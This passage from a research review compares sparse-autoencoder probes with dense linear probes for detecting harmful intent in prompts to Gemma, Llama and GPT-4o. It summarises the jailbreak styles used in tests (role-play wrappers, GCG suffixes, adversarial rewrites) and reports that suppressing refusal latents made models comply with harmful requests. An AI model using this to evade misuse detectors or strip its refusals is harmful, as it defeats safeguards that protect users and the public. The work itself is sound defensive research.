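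Fine-tuning with reset latents could leave an SAE less interpretable than the original, although the probes built on it improved. The team estimated interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from example texts, then use that description to predict how strongly the latent fires on new texts. Smith and colleagues think interpretability may have fallen because the short fine-tuning run gave the new latents too little training.

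### A near-perfect dense probe and weaker sparse ones

The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set, which contained jailbreaks, rewordings and sources it had never seen. On that set, it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in at most about one pair in a thousand. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how little its performance dropped on the new data.

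In its summary, Google DeepMind describes single latents as much worse than the dense probe and unable to fit even the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped considerably, and the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe on the OOD set. The fine-tuned dictionaries therefore did contain latents that roughly track harmful intent, but none tracked it as well as a direction learned from labels.

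Probes with more latents reached near-perfect scores on familiar prompts, but the post is inconsistent about how many they needed. Its summary says fitting the training set takes around 20, while the results section says five or more leave only a small gap to the dense probe. Both may be true, if five latents come close to the dense probe and a complete fit takes about 20. The difference matters to anyone who wants to understand the resulting rule, since a person can check five latents against their descriptions much more easily than 20.

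On the OOD set, the k-sparse probes lost more of their performance than the dense probe did, the opposite of the prediction. This held for both of the team's methods of selecting latents, ranking by class means and the L1 penalty, so the choice of method is unlikely to be the cause. Fine-tuned SAEs again did better than the originals, particularly among SAEs with few latents active at a time, but they still fell short of the dense probe. According to the summary, fine-tuning closed about half the gap.

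The exact figures that the team published for the SAEs concern the reconstruction. They show how much performance a linear probe loses when it reads the SAE's approximation in place of the real activations:

| SAE | Training | In-distribution test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Losing the information that the SAE leaves out has a negligible effect on familiar prompts, but it lowers the AUROC on unfamiliar ones from about 0.999 to about 0.95. The share of harmful-harmless pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order therefore rises from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Other cues can probably replace the missing information when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. An SAE can thus look harmless on a random held-out sample and still remove much of the information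 a detector needs after a distribution shift.

This figure also helps to locate the problem. The probe on the reconstruction can draw on every active latent, so limiting a probe to a few latents can't be the whole reason why SAE probes fell short. The shrinkage that Bricken and colleagues suspected in Anthropic's SAEs is a less likely culprit here. It comes from a penalty on the size of the active latents, whereas the Gemma Scope SAEs have a penalty only on their number. They also use an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves a latent's value unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below:

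JumpReLU(x) = x if x > θ, and 0 otherwise

Fine-tuning reduced the OOD loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. If it closed half the gap elsewhere, it must have done so mainly for probes on a few latents. Training on conversations probably concentrated the relevant signal in fewer latents but recovered little of what the SAE had been losing.

### The question-mark latent

The SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one of them seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that some of the Alpaca prompts were questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A classifier could therefore treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless, and miss harmful requests phrased as questions.

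The team found other formatting differences, including that prompts from one source tended to end in brackets, and made the formatting of the two datasets uniform before the final experiments. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts by hand. A latent that fires on question marks is easy to recognize, but the weights of a dense probe are spread over dimensions without individual meanings, so a reliance on punctuation doesn't stand out.

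Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and had a lower OOD score as a result. The dense probe in the published comparison had therefore already benefited from an SAE, which the team acknowledges tilts the result somewhat against SAEs. The team did not publish a score for a dense probe trained on the uncleaned data, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

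There are two reasons not to make too much of this result. Smith and colleagues think that a simpler method from Kantamneni and colleagues, looking at the texts that a linear probe scores highest, would also have worked for them. And because the flaw is in the prompts, not in Gemma, a developer could find it with an SAE for a smaller model, then train an ordinary probe on the model it wants to protect. The developer would then use the SAE only before deployment, not in the detector.

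### How demanding the test was

The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could have scored at most 0.001 higher. The experiment could therefore show that SAE probes do worse or about equally well, but it could hardly show that they do better. This makes it weaker evidence about harder cases, where a dense probe fails and sparse features might still work.

The result is still informative. The sparse probes could have tied with the dense probe, and by the team's own standard even a near-tie would have counted in favour of SAEs. Part of the prediction was that sparse probes would lose little performance when the data changed, which they could have done without beating the dense probe. They lost more than the dense probe did, and the ceiling can't explain that.

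Labelling mistakes make the dense probe's score look even more impressive, or a little suspicious. Cui and colleagues calculate that if one in ten candidate prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8 percent of the accepted prompts would still be toxic, though they put the real share lower. If 1.8 percent of all the examples labelled harmless in a test were actually harmful, even a perfect detector would have an expected AUROC of only about 0.991. The OOD set in DeepMind's test must have had cleaner labels than this, perhaps because over-refusal prompts made up only part of it.

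The jailbreaks may have been easier to detect than they look. The team describes adding them only to harmful prompts, so in the training data the text of a jailbreak is a reliable sign of harm. A probe could learn to detect instructions to play an unscrupulous character, regardless of what the user asks that character to do. Testing on Evil Confidant would not have revealed this, because it is also a role-play and also appears only with harmful requests. A fairer test would include harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, such as a user asking a villainous persona for a pancake recipe. Without such requests, a probe could score well partly by detecting jailbreaks rather than harmful intent.

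The jailbreaks also left the harmful request readable. In Assogba and colleagues' terms, they are closer to wrappers than to rewrites, and paraphrasing the request would have been a greater change. A suffix like the GCG string is an especially mild change for a detector that takes its highest score over all tokens. Gemma computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so text added at the end can't alter the activations on the request or the detector's scores there.

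Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and has used SAE probes to detect personal data, lists the DeepMind study among evaluations that may underestimate SAEs because they involve minimal distribution shift. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the question, but the dense probe's results partly support its criticism, since that probe's performance barely changed on the new data. The SAE probes' results support it less, because the shift lowered the AUROC of a probe on the original SAE's reconstruction by nearly 0.05.

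The sources, jailbreaks and rewordings all changed together, so the overall OOD score can't show which change made the SAE probes perform worse. The probes may have missed new jailbreaks, which would let harmful requests through, or they may have raised false alarms on over-refusal prompts and requests for synonyms, which would annoy ordinary users. The AUROC also doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the dense probe would catch at a very low false positive rate.

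The evidence is also narrow because it comes from one layer of one model with 9 billion parameters. Nobody outside Google can rebuild the full OOD set, because one of its datasets is internal. The scores of the single latents and the k-sparse probes appear only in plots, so others can't compare exact values. Reporting scores this way is normal for informal notes, and the team was open about the format. But as a result, the best-documented number is the loss from reconstruction, which concerns a probe that nobody would deploy.

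On balance, the study is good evidence that a dense probe can generalize across a moderate shift and that these SAEs lost information the probe needed. It is weaker evidence about severe shifts. The result is somewhat more credible because the team had built the SAEs, retrained them when they did badly, and still reported that they did worse than the dense probe.

### The decision to deprioritize SAE research

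When it published the results, the team announced that it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. It no longer expected that a little more work would make language models easy to interpret, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in the method. It kept SAEs as one tool among several, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour and faulty data. It also wanted to pursue other subjects, such as comparing the internals of related models and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

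The probe experiment alone would not have led to this. Smith and colleagues call its results disheartening but not enough for a change of direction. They also pointed to parallel work with negative results:

- Kantamneni and colleagues on probing in general;
- Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model;
- Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark AxBench compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output;
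- Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on detecting deception, where linear probes again did better than SAE probes.

These studies aren't all independent of DeepMind's, since two members of its team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Still, the tasks differ enough that a flaw in the harmful-intent data could not explain all of the failures.

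The successes seemed less impressive to the team. The tasks on which SAEs had clearly beaten a baseline were often narrow or somewhat artificial, such as controlling whether a model writes regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that an SAE can easily capture in a latent. Researchers had also found faults in SAEs themselves. Some concepts have no latent, and some latents fail to fire on clear examples of their concept. In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some examples, leaving unexplained gaps in where the general latent fires.

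In a public exchange with Marks, who thought the experiment revealed little about SAEs in particular, Nanda said that all this evidence together had changed his mind. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight the probe experiment deserved. The size of the gap mattered most to him. He would have been content with SAE probes that did slightly worse than dense ones, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because they were flawed or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

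Smith and colleagues proposed several such explanations and concluded that the cause was probably a mixture of them. They thought future SAE research should look for the causes of such failures and focus less on slightly improving reconstruction with the same number of active latents. They saw promise in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce feature absorption with a fairly small change to the training objective.

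DeepMind's later work only partly followed the announcement. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* confirmed that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and was choosing problems where it could measure practical progress. The same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) introduced an even larger collection of SAEs and related tools, covering every layer of all the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It uses Matryoshka training and includes tools made for the chat versions of the models. Google DeepMind lists jailbreaks among the problems it hopes researchers will study with the new SAEs, but the release announcement doesn't include a new comparison with linear probes.

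## Early to mid 2025: other tests of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data

Smith and colleagues tested one task on one model, so their result may be specific to that setup. Researchers tested SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data in five other studies between February and May 2025. Only one of these used jailbreaks as the unfamiliar data, and its labels concern refusal, not intent. The others dealt with toxic or violent text, questions that a model can't answer, and simple properties of sentences. They are still relevant because the argument for sparse features didn't depend on harm. If latents match concepts, a probe on a few of them should remain accurate on unfamiliar data for most concepts.

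### Eight shifted tasks

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published results on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For eight of them, they used test data that differed from the training data in a known way:

- Three tasks ask whether a sentence contains a certain phrase, such as "living room" or "social security". Here they changed the language of the sentences.
- Three tasks ask whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician. Here they altered the form of the names or substituted cartoon characters.
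- Two tasks are standard language tests, one on grammar and one on logical entailment. Here they used existing "extreme" versions from a collection called GLUE-X.

They trained the probes on up to 1,024 familiar examples per task and tested them on 300 shifted ones, using the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In most of the paper, they used validation data to choose between SAE probes and other methods. Validation data that resembles the training set can't be used to tell which method works best under a shift, so here they compared logistic regression on raw activations with a probe on one SAE.

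Logistic regression did better overall, but the size of the average gap is unclear because Kantamneni and colleagues plot the eight pairs of AUROC scores without listing them. The SAE probe was probably not as strong as it could have been. The researchers chose this SAE, which has about 131,000 latents with 114 active per token on average, because the public website Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. They also had an SAE of the same size with 193 active latents, and they had found that SAEs with more active latents make better probes.

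The result agrees with the one DeepMind published a month later, although the tasks and distribution shifts were quite different. The two results aren't fully independent, because both teams used Gemma Scope SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and a weakness in those SAEs could have affected both tests.

### The "living room" latent

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two reasons why the SAE probes might have done worse. The probes could have used latents only spuriously related to the task, or relevant latents that stopped working on the new data. If the first reason was the main one, removing the spuriously related latents should restore most of the lost performance.

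They tried this on three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest difference between class means and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance, and was told to rank a latent lower if the shift was likely to make it misleading. Finally, they trained probes on the top-ranked latent alone, on the top two, and so on up to all eight.

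These are the eight latents for the "living room" task, in o1's order, with the AUROC that each achieved alone:

| Latent responds to | English validation sentences | French test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, especially indoor ones, and times | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places, attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
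| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent for technical terms is a clear case of spurious correlation. It predicted the label very well in English, presumably because the sentences without the phrase tended to be more technical, but it was useless in French. But the latent for living rooms, which o1 ranked first, also fell from almost perfect in English to 0.64 in French. That was slightly below the score of the latent for laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last.

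Pruning from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task. Both gains are small for a test of 300 examples. For "living room", the remaining latent still scored 0.35 lower in French than in English, about 15 times the gain from pruning. Kantamneni and colleagues write that pruning increased the AUROC on the politician task by 0.077, but the change was probably a decrease, because they conclude that the task needs all eight latents and count it as a failure of pruning in their appendix.

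To see why the most relevant latent had failed, they had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured how strongly the latent fired on each version. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, which suggests that it largely detected an English expression rather than a type of room. Because the latent's description did not mention this, a person checking the probe before deployment would probably have approved it.

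By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired in several languages. A latent can evidently represent a concept across languages, but a sensible description isn't enough to show that it does. The task was also an unusual test of concepts because the training label was the presence of a specific English phrase. A latent for that phrase solves the task as trained and fails only on the French test. A harmful-intent detector trained only on English prompts has a similar problem, because a latent for an English way of asking for a weapon would look as good in training as a latent for the request itself.

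### Answerable questions in five settings

The shift in Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, was a change of subject and type of question. They looked for latents that indicate whether the model has the information to answer a question. Like harmful intent, answerability is an abstract property that takes different forms in different settings. The main training set was 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. They then tested on four other sets:

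- IDK, with short passages and questions in a similar style;
- BoolQ, with passages and yes-or-no questions;
- equations, where an unanswerable example might give values for n and u but ask for n times t;
- celebrities, where the question is the age of a person in the news, who is either a well-known actor or someone with an invented name.

They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, and compared probes on single latents with linear probes on raw activations. Their main results come from reading each latent before the SAE sets weak values to zero. At that stage, the value of latent i is

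aᵢ = eᵢ·h + bᵢ

where eᵢ is the latent's row in the encoder matrix. This is a weighted sum of the raw activations, just like a linear probe. The comparison is then between a direction that the SAE found without labels and one that logistic regression learned from labels. Any information that the SAE loses through sparsity plays no part in it. Heindrich and colleagues also tested the latents in their usual sparse form. They found fewer relevant ones, but the overall results were similar.

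The best latents at layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on new SQuAD questions, and the linear probes reached about 0.9. Neither method was consistently better on the other datasets. Several latents and the linear probe did well on equations, and a few latents matched the linear probe on IDK. Some latents did considerably better than chance on celebrities, while the linear probe did badly. The latents transferred poorly to BoolQ.

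At layer 20, most results were worse, including those on equations. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched on each dataset separately, they found a latent for each that classified it with over 80 percent accuracy. The dictionary contained useful latents for every dataset, but they didn't find them by searching on SQuAD. This is a serious problem for detecting new kinds of misuse, because a developer can't select latents using examples that don't exist yet.

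Heindrich and colleagues also combined latents into groups of up to five, adding promising ones one at a time. Larger groups did better on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single latent, and sometimes worse. Choosing that best latent requires labels from the unfamiliar data. The comparison also included several latents but only one type of linear probe, which made it more likely that at least one latent would transfer well by luck.

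The linear probes were not reliable either. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten on different samples of SQuAD. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot, so small changes in the training data can greatly affect accuracy after a shift. Both methods transferred considerably worse when trained on BoolQ instead of SQuAD. Every unanswerable example in BoolQ pairs a passage with a question from a similar example, so a probe can learn to recognize mismatched pairs without learning about answerability in general.

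By contrast, rewording the instructions around each SQuAD passage in five ways made little difference to either method. A detector can therefore look robust in a test that changes only the prompt's wording, even though it would fail on a new type of question.

### Toxic text in new languages

Among these studies, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for SAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They classified text using SAEs for three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, screening harmful prompts and recognizing toxic text in several languages.

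Their classifier doesn't depend on a small set of latents. It adds up each latent's values over all tokens, then reduces the total Fᵢ to a yes-or-no input:

Fᵢ(binary) = 1 if Fᵢ > 1, and 0 otherwise

The result records which latents fired appreciably somewhere in the text but not how strongly. A logistic regression then uses all the latents, between about 16,000 and 131,000, so the experiment tests whether latents are good inputs but doesn't show whether a few would be enough.

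Gallifant and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of its members and rarely assigns other texts to it. The SAE classifiers generally scored above 0.8 and often beat both a word-frequency classifier and a linear probe on the last token. But they were tested with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each random fifth of a dataset in turn and trains on the rest, so the results for jailbreaks and harmful prompts are evidence about familiar data.

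One test on unfamiliar data was to train a toxicity classifier in one language and apply it to another. Classifiers trained on English scored 15 to 20 percent lower on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on those languages. Translating the texts into English first did not help.

Across all pairs of languages, the full set of latents produced the highest individual scores but also the widest spread, much of it caused by transfer from German to Chinese. Probes on the last token never scored as high but varied less. The results for small sets of latents are hard to interpret because Gallifant and colleagues first say that sets of 10, 20 or 50 consistently lagged behind the other methods, then that they had a higher average and less variation than the full set. If the second statement is right, restricting the number of latents made transfer more reliable, as the original hypothesis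 predicted.

For a safeguard, consistency probably matters more than the best score, because nobody knows in advance which languages or tricks attackers will use. Gallifant and colleagues list adversarial conditions and changes of domain, such as from news to social media, as topics for further study. Their results support using SAE classifiers to sort familiar kinds of harmful text, but give less reason to rely on them when the data changes.

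### When pooled latents beat raw activations

Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI also found that SAE probes could beat ordinary ones on familiar data (*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, 2025). They used activations from a version of GPT-4o, a much more capable model than those in the other studies. They trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on the base model's activations, then fine-tuned it on conversations, without adding text chosen for the classification tasks.

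They tested four tasks. In two, the probe had to recognize harassment or violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts. In the other two, it had to tell correct from incorrect answers to factual questions, and positive from negative film reviews. The SAE probes used up to 1,000 latents, selected by class means. For harassment, ten latents were enough for competitive results with the largest training set.

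SAE probes did better than ordinary linear probes under fairly specific conditions:

- The test data resembled the training data.
- The SAE probe took each latent's highest value over the whole text, while the ordinary probe read only the last token.
- The relevant information was probably spread over many tokens, as with violence in a long conversation.

Film reviews did not meet the last condition. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token contains most of the information about a review's sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. Max-pooled latents did worse than the ordinary probe when there were few training examples, and using only the last token's latents worked better.

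Max-pooling the raw activations didn't help, but the advantage could still have come from access to the whole text rather than from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested this on familiar data from 60 of their tasks. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks when both read only the last token, and max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6 percent. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to and reads the raw activations there. Tillman and Mossing did not include such a baseline, and neither did Gallifant and colleagues, so both studies may overstate the benefit of the SAE.

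Tillman and Mossing used the harassment and violence passages to test classifiers on unfamiliar data. In one test, they trained on English and tested on other languages. In another, they switched between single messages and longer conversations from training to testing, though their descriptions differ on which of the two they trained on. The two shifts and two categories made four comparisons.

In two of the four, SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary probes with the same score on familiar data. The gap appeared mainly when the language changed and was smaller when the format changed. Comparing probes with the same score on familiar data isolates the effect of the shift, but it doesn't directly show which probe would do better in another language if both had the same training examples, because the SAE probe would often score higher on familiar data. The test sets were small, with 522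 passages for each category before the split by language or format.

Tillman and Mossing had more success with a method that doesn't need an SAE. They gave the model the passage followed by a question, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end. This probe generalized as well as or better than the ordinary probe in all four comparisons. The model has to process the passage again with the question added, which takes more compute than reading activations it has already computed.

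### A classifier that predicts refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues compared a classifier on a few SAE latents with a dense probe on jailbroken prompts. They counted a prompt as correctly classified if the classifier called it harmless, so a higher score does not indicate better detection of harmful intent. The latent classifier scored 0.85 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the dense probe scored 0.52 and 0.03.

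Most of the paper is about how models refuse. To find the latents responsible, Yeo and colleagues first selected those whose directions resemble the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each latent contributes to the model starting its answer with "I", as in "I cannot help". They repeated this for seven categories of harm and kept the latents found in all seven, which left seven latents for Gemma and ten for Llama. Changing these latents' values made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

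The classification experiment used WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic prompts. Some of its harmful prompts are plain, while others are adversarial rewrites that make the request look innocent. One rewrite asks politely and hypothetically how an unauthorized person might get into someone's online accounts. Yeo and colleagues trained both classifiers on plain harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested them on new plain harmful prompts and on only those adversarial prompts that had made the model comply.

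For the plain prompts, "harmful" was the correct answer. For the successful jailbreaks, Yeo and colleagues expected a probe that had isolated refusal to answer "harmless", because the model did not refuse. Under the definition that Smith and colleagues used, these prompts are still harmful. Reversing the scores on the jailbreaks shows how the same classifiers would do as detectors of harmful intent:

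| Model | Classifier | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Jailbreaks not flagged (the original score) | Jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Dense probe | 85% | 52% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal latents | 88% | 85% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense probe | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal latents | 83% | 66% | 34% |

As a safeguard against misuse, the classifier on refusal latents would miss most successful jailbreaks, while the dense probe for Llama would flag nearly all of them. The dense probe's result doesn't prove that it detects intent well, because the test included no harmless prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 percent, and a random control that Yeo and colleagues tested on Llama flagged 99 percent of both types of prompt. WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts in adversarial style, which could have shown whether the probe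 distinguishes harmful intent from harmless intent.

The training data fitted two rules equally well, as in the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues. On plain prompts, the model nearly always refuses when the user wants something harmful and complies otherwise, so a classifier could learn to detect either harmful intent or refusal. In a successful jailbreak, the user wants something harmful but the model does not refuse. The latents predicted refusal because Yeo and colleagues had chosen them for their role in producing it, so the result is weak evidence about sparsity. A fair comparison for predicting refusal would give the dense probe similar help, for instance by training it on whether the model refused or by using the refusal direction.

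The study's other measurements are more useful for detecting intent. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o turn successful jailbreaks back into openly harmful requests and kept the pairs in which the target model refused the open version. The refusal latents were less active on the jailbreaks than on the open versions, by 73 percent in Gemma and 40 percent in Llama. A separate group of latents, for harmful concepts such as violence, was less active by 49 percent in Gemma and 10 percent in Llama. Most of the harm signal therefore remained in Llama, which fits the separation that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal. In Gemma, the jailbreaks weakened both signals, perhaps because they replaced the harmful verbs that some latents respond to. Yeo and colleagues trained their classifier only on the refusal latents, although training one on the harm latents would have been the natural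 test of whether sparse features can detect the intent behind a jailbreak.

### The results by shift and label

| Shift | Label | Study | Latents compared with raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, altered names, harder examples | Phrases, facts about people, grammar, entailment | Kantamneni and colleagues | Worse overall |
| New language | Toxic text | Gallifant and colleagues | Higher best scores, less consistent |
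| New language | Harassment, violence | Tillman and Mossing | Mostly worse |
| Single messages or conversations | Harassment, violence | Tillman and Mossing | Similar |
| New wording of the instructions | Answerability | Heindrich and colleagues | Little change in either |
| New type of question | Answerability | Heindrich and colleagues | Inconsistent in both |
| Adversarial rewrites | Refusal | Yeo and colleagues | Better at predicting refusal |

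The most common shift was a change of language, on which latents usually performed worse or less consistently than raw activations. The exception was Anthropic's bioweapons classifier, which did better with latents than with raw activations on translated and encoded prompts. This may be because Anthropic had added biology text to its SAE's training data, while the later groups used SAEs without such additions. The academic-formatting latent may also account for some of the advantage.

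The labels limit what these results can show about harmful intent. A passage about violence is labeled violent whatever the user wants done with it, so a latent that tracks the topic can do well. That should make the task easier for an SAE than detecting intent, but SAE probes still generalized worse in half of the comparisons on harassment and violence. None of the five studies used labels of user intent to test classifiers on unfamiliar sources or jailbreaks, so DeepMind's experiment remained the only direct test.

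The study's SAE probes had weaknesses similar to those found with other labels and, at OpenAI, with a different model and SAE, so the problem was not specific to the study's setup. The near-perfect score of its dense probe looks more unusual. Linear probes for answerability failed on one new dataset, and their results on others varied widely depending on which examples happened to be in their training data.

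## Why the sparse classifiers generalized worse: explanations from 2025 and 2026

SAE probes had similar trouble with other labels and other kinds of shift, so DeepMind's result needs an explanation that isn't specific to one dataset. Smith and colleagues proposed four and guessed that the truth was a mixture. The explanations call for different remedies. If the SAEs were badly trained, better ones might still make good detectors. But if harmful intent can't be reduced to a few concepts, a short list of latents won't be enough to detect it, however good the SAE is.

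| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts | Sparse probes fall short even with a perfect SAE | None within sparse probing |
| The SAE learns the relevant concepts uncleanly | Better-trained SAEs narrow the gap | Better training |
| Some necessary directions have no latent | Probes on the SAE's reconstruction also do worse | Larger or more specialized dictionaries |
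| Spurious patterns have latents just as good as those for the true signal | Removing misleading latents restores performance | Human review of the latents, cleaner data |

### Harmful intent as a function of many concepts

The original argument for sparse probes may have been wrong to assume that a short rule over a few concepts could reproduce the label "harmful". Even if an SAE had exactly one latent for each concept the model uses, there might be no simple rule over five or ten latents that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If so, single latents should do badly, performance should improve only as the probe gets more latents, and a better SAE should make little difference.

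The first two predictions fit DeepMind's results, since single latents could not fit even the training set and the k-sparse probes needed between 5 and 20 latents. Smith and colleagues also note that Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes did better on simple datasets, where the dictionary had one highly relevant latent, than on subtle ones. The third prediction fits less well. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe, so at least part of the problem lay in the SAEs.

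The dense probe, a single direction learned from HarmBench and Alpaca, ranked prompts from other sources almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues noticed that this is hard to reconcile with another possible explanation, that harmful intent is a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever writes the labelling rules. A rule made of a few concepts would then need many exceptions, but the dense probe would not have ranked those prompts so well if the labels were largely a matter of taste.

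One direction in activation space is enough to detect harmful intent, but no small set of latents detects it as well. A short calculation shows that these findings are compatible.

### A toy example with ten kinds of harm

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a model distinguishes ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, stalking and weapons, and that an SAE has exactly one latent for each. The ten kinds have something in common, so their directions overlap:

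dᵢ = 0.5 s + 0.87 uᵢ

All ten kinds share the direction s, while uᵢ is specific to kind i. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the factor 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) gives dᵢ length 1 too. A prompt of kind i has activations h = dᵢ, and a harmless prompt has h = 0. Because the dictionary is perfect, latent i is 1 on a prompt of kind i and every other latent is 0.

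The training data contains only kinds 1 to 5. Three probes then give these scores:

| Probe | Kinds 1 to 5 | Kinds 6 to 10 | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, along the shared direction s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dense, difference between class means | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sparse, latents 1 to 5 with a weight of 1 each | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A dense probe along s gives every kind of harm a score of 0.5, including the five absent from its training data. The sparse probe gives unseen kinds a score of 0, the same as harmless prompts. On the unseen kinds, the dense probe therefore has an AUROC of 1.0 and the sparse probe 0.5, which is chance.

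It might seem unfair to hand the dense probe the right direction, since training only shows it five kinds. But the difference between the class means is

w = 0.5 s + 0.17 (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅)

and this still contains a good deal of s. It gives unseen kinds a lower score than familiar ones, 0.25 against 0.40, but ranks them above all harmless prompts. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty would learn the same direction in this symmetrical case.

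Allowing the sparse probe more latents would not help. Latents 6 to 10 never fire on the training prompts, so the labels provide no evidence for giving them any weight. The dictionary has split what the ten kinds share across separate latents, and a probe that receives only latent values has no information about how latent 7 resembles latents 1 to 5. Sparsity can therefore worsen generalization even when the dictionary has no flaws.

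The dense probe does better in this example because the shared direction s really does indicate harmful intent. If s stood for a commanding tone, the dense probe would flag harmless commands. The example also can't explain all of DeepMind's results. In the example, a probe on the reconstruction would do as well as one on the raw activations, because the decoder turns latent 7 back into a vector that contains s. But DeepMind's reconstruction probes lost performance on unfamiliar prompts, so the dictionaries must have had other faults.

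### Absorbed and split concepts

The sparse probe would generalize if it had an eleventh latent for the shared direction s. Feature absorption is one reason an SAE may fail to learn that latent properly.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for danger in general, with direction g, and another for bombs, with direction b. A request for bomb-making instructions has the activations g + b, which the SAE can reconstruct using both latents. But SAE training penalizes active latents, and it can reduce the penalty by changing the bomb latent's direction to g + b and keeping the danger latent off whenever bombs come up. The reconstruction is just as accurate and uses one latent instead of two. In Anthropic's SAEs, the penalty depends on how strongly each latent activates and the length of its direction. If g and b have length 1 and are at right angles, this change reduces the penalty from 2 to about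 1.41.

The bomb latent has now absorbed part of the general concept. The danger latent still fires on most dangerous content, and a person looking at examples would probably label it "danger", but it doesn't fire on bombs or on any other subject whose latent has absorbed part of the concept. A sparse probe can fill the gaps that show up in its training data by adding the specific latents. If one of these subjects is absent from training, the probe misses harmful requests about it because the danger latent doesn't fire and the specific latent has no weight. Absorption can therefore make a dictionary with a general latent behave much like the one in the toy example.

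DeepMind's team lists absorption among the known flaws of SAEs but does not report measuring it in the latents for harmful intent. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, testing how well SAEs and probes separate concepts when the right answer is known. They generated 382,459 training and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, each labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They studied the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using several types of SAE.

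Mueller and colleagues found that most latents responded to only one concept, but that concepts tended to depend on several latents, which they call feature splitting. Sparse probes generally improved until they used about ten latents. Ordinary linear probes identified the concepts considerably better than SAEs did, and the researchers recommend supervised methods when the target concept is known in advance.

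Even a concept as simple as tense or sentiment can take ten latents, so DeepMind's 5 to 20 for harmful intent seem unremarkable. Needing many latents is also weaker evidence that harmful intent consists of many concepts, because an SAE may split a simple concept across many latents. The study used artificial sentences and no harmful prompts, so it shows that such splitting is common but not that it caused DeepMind's result.

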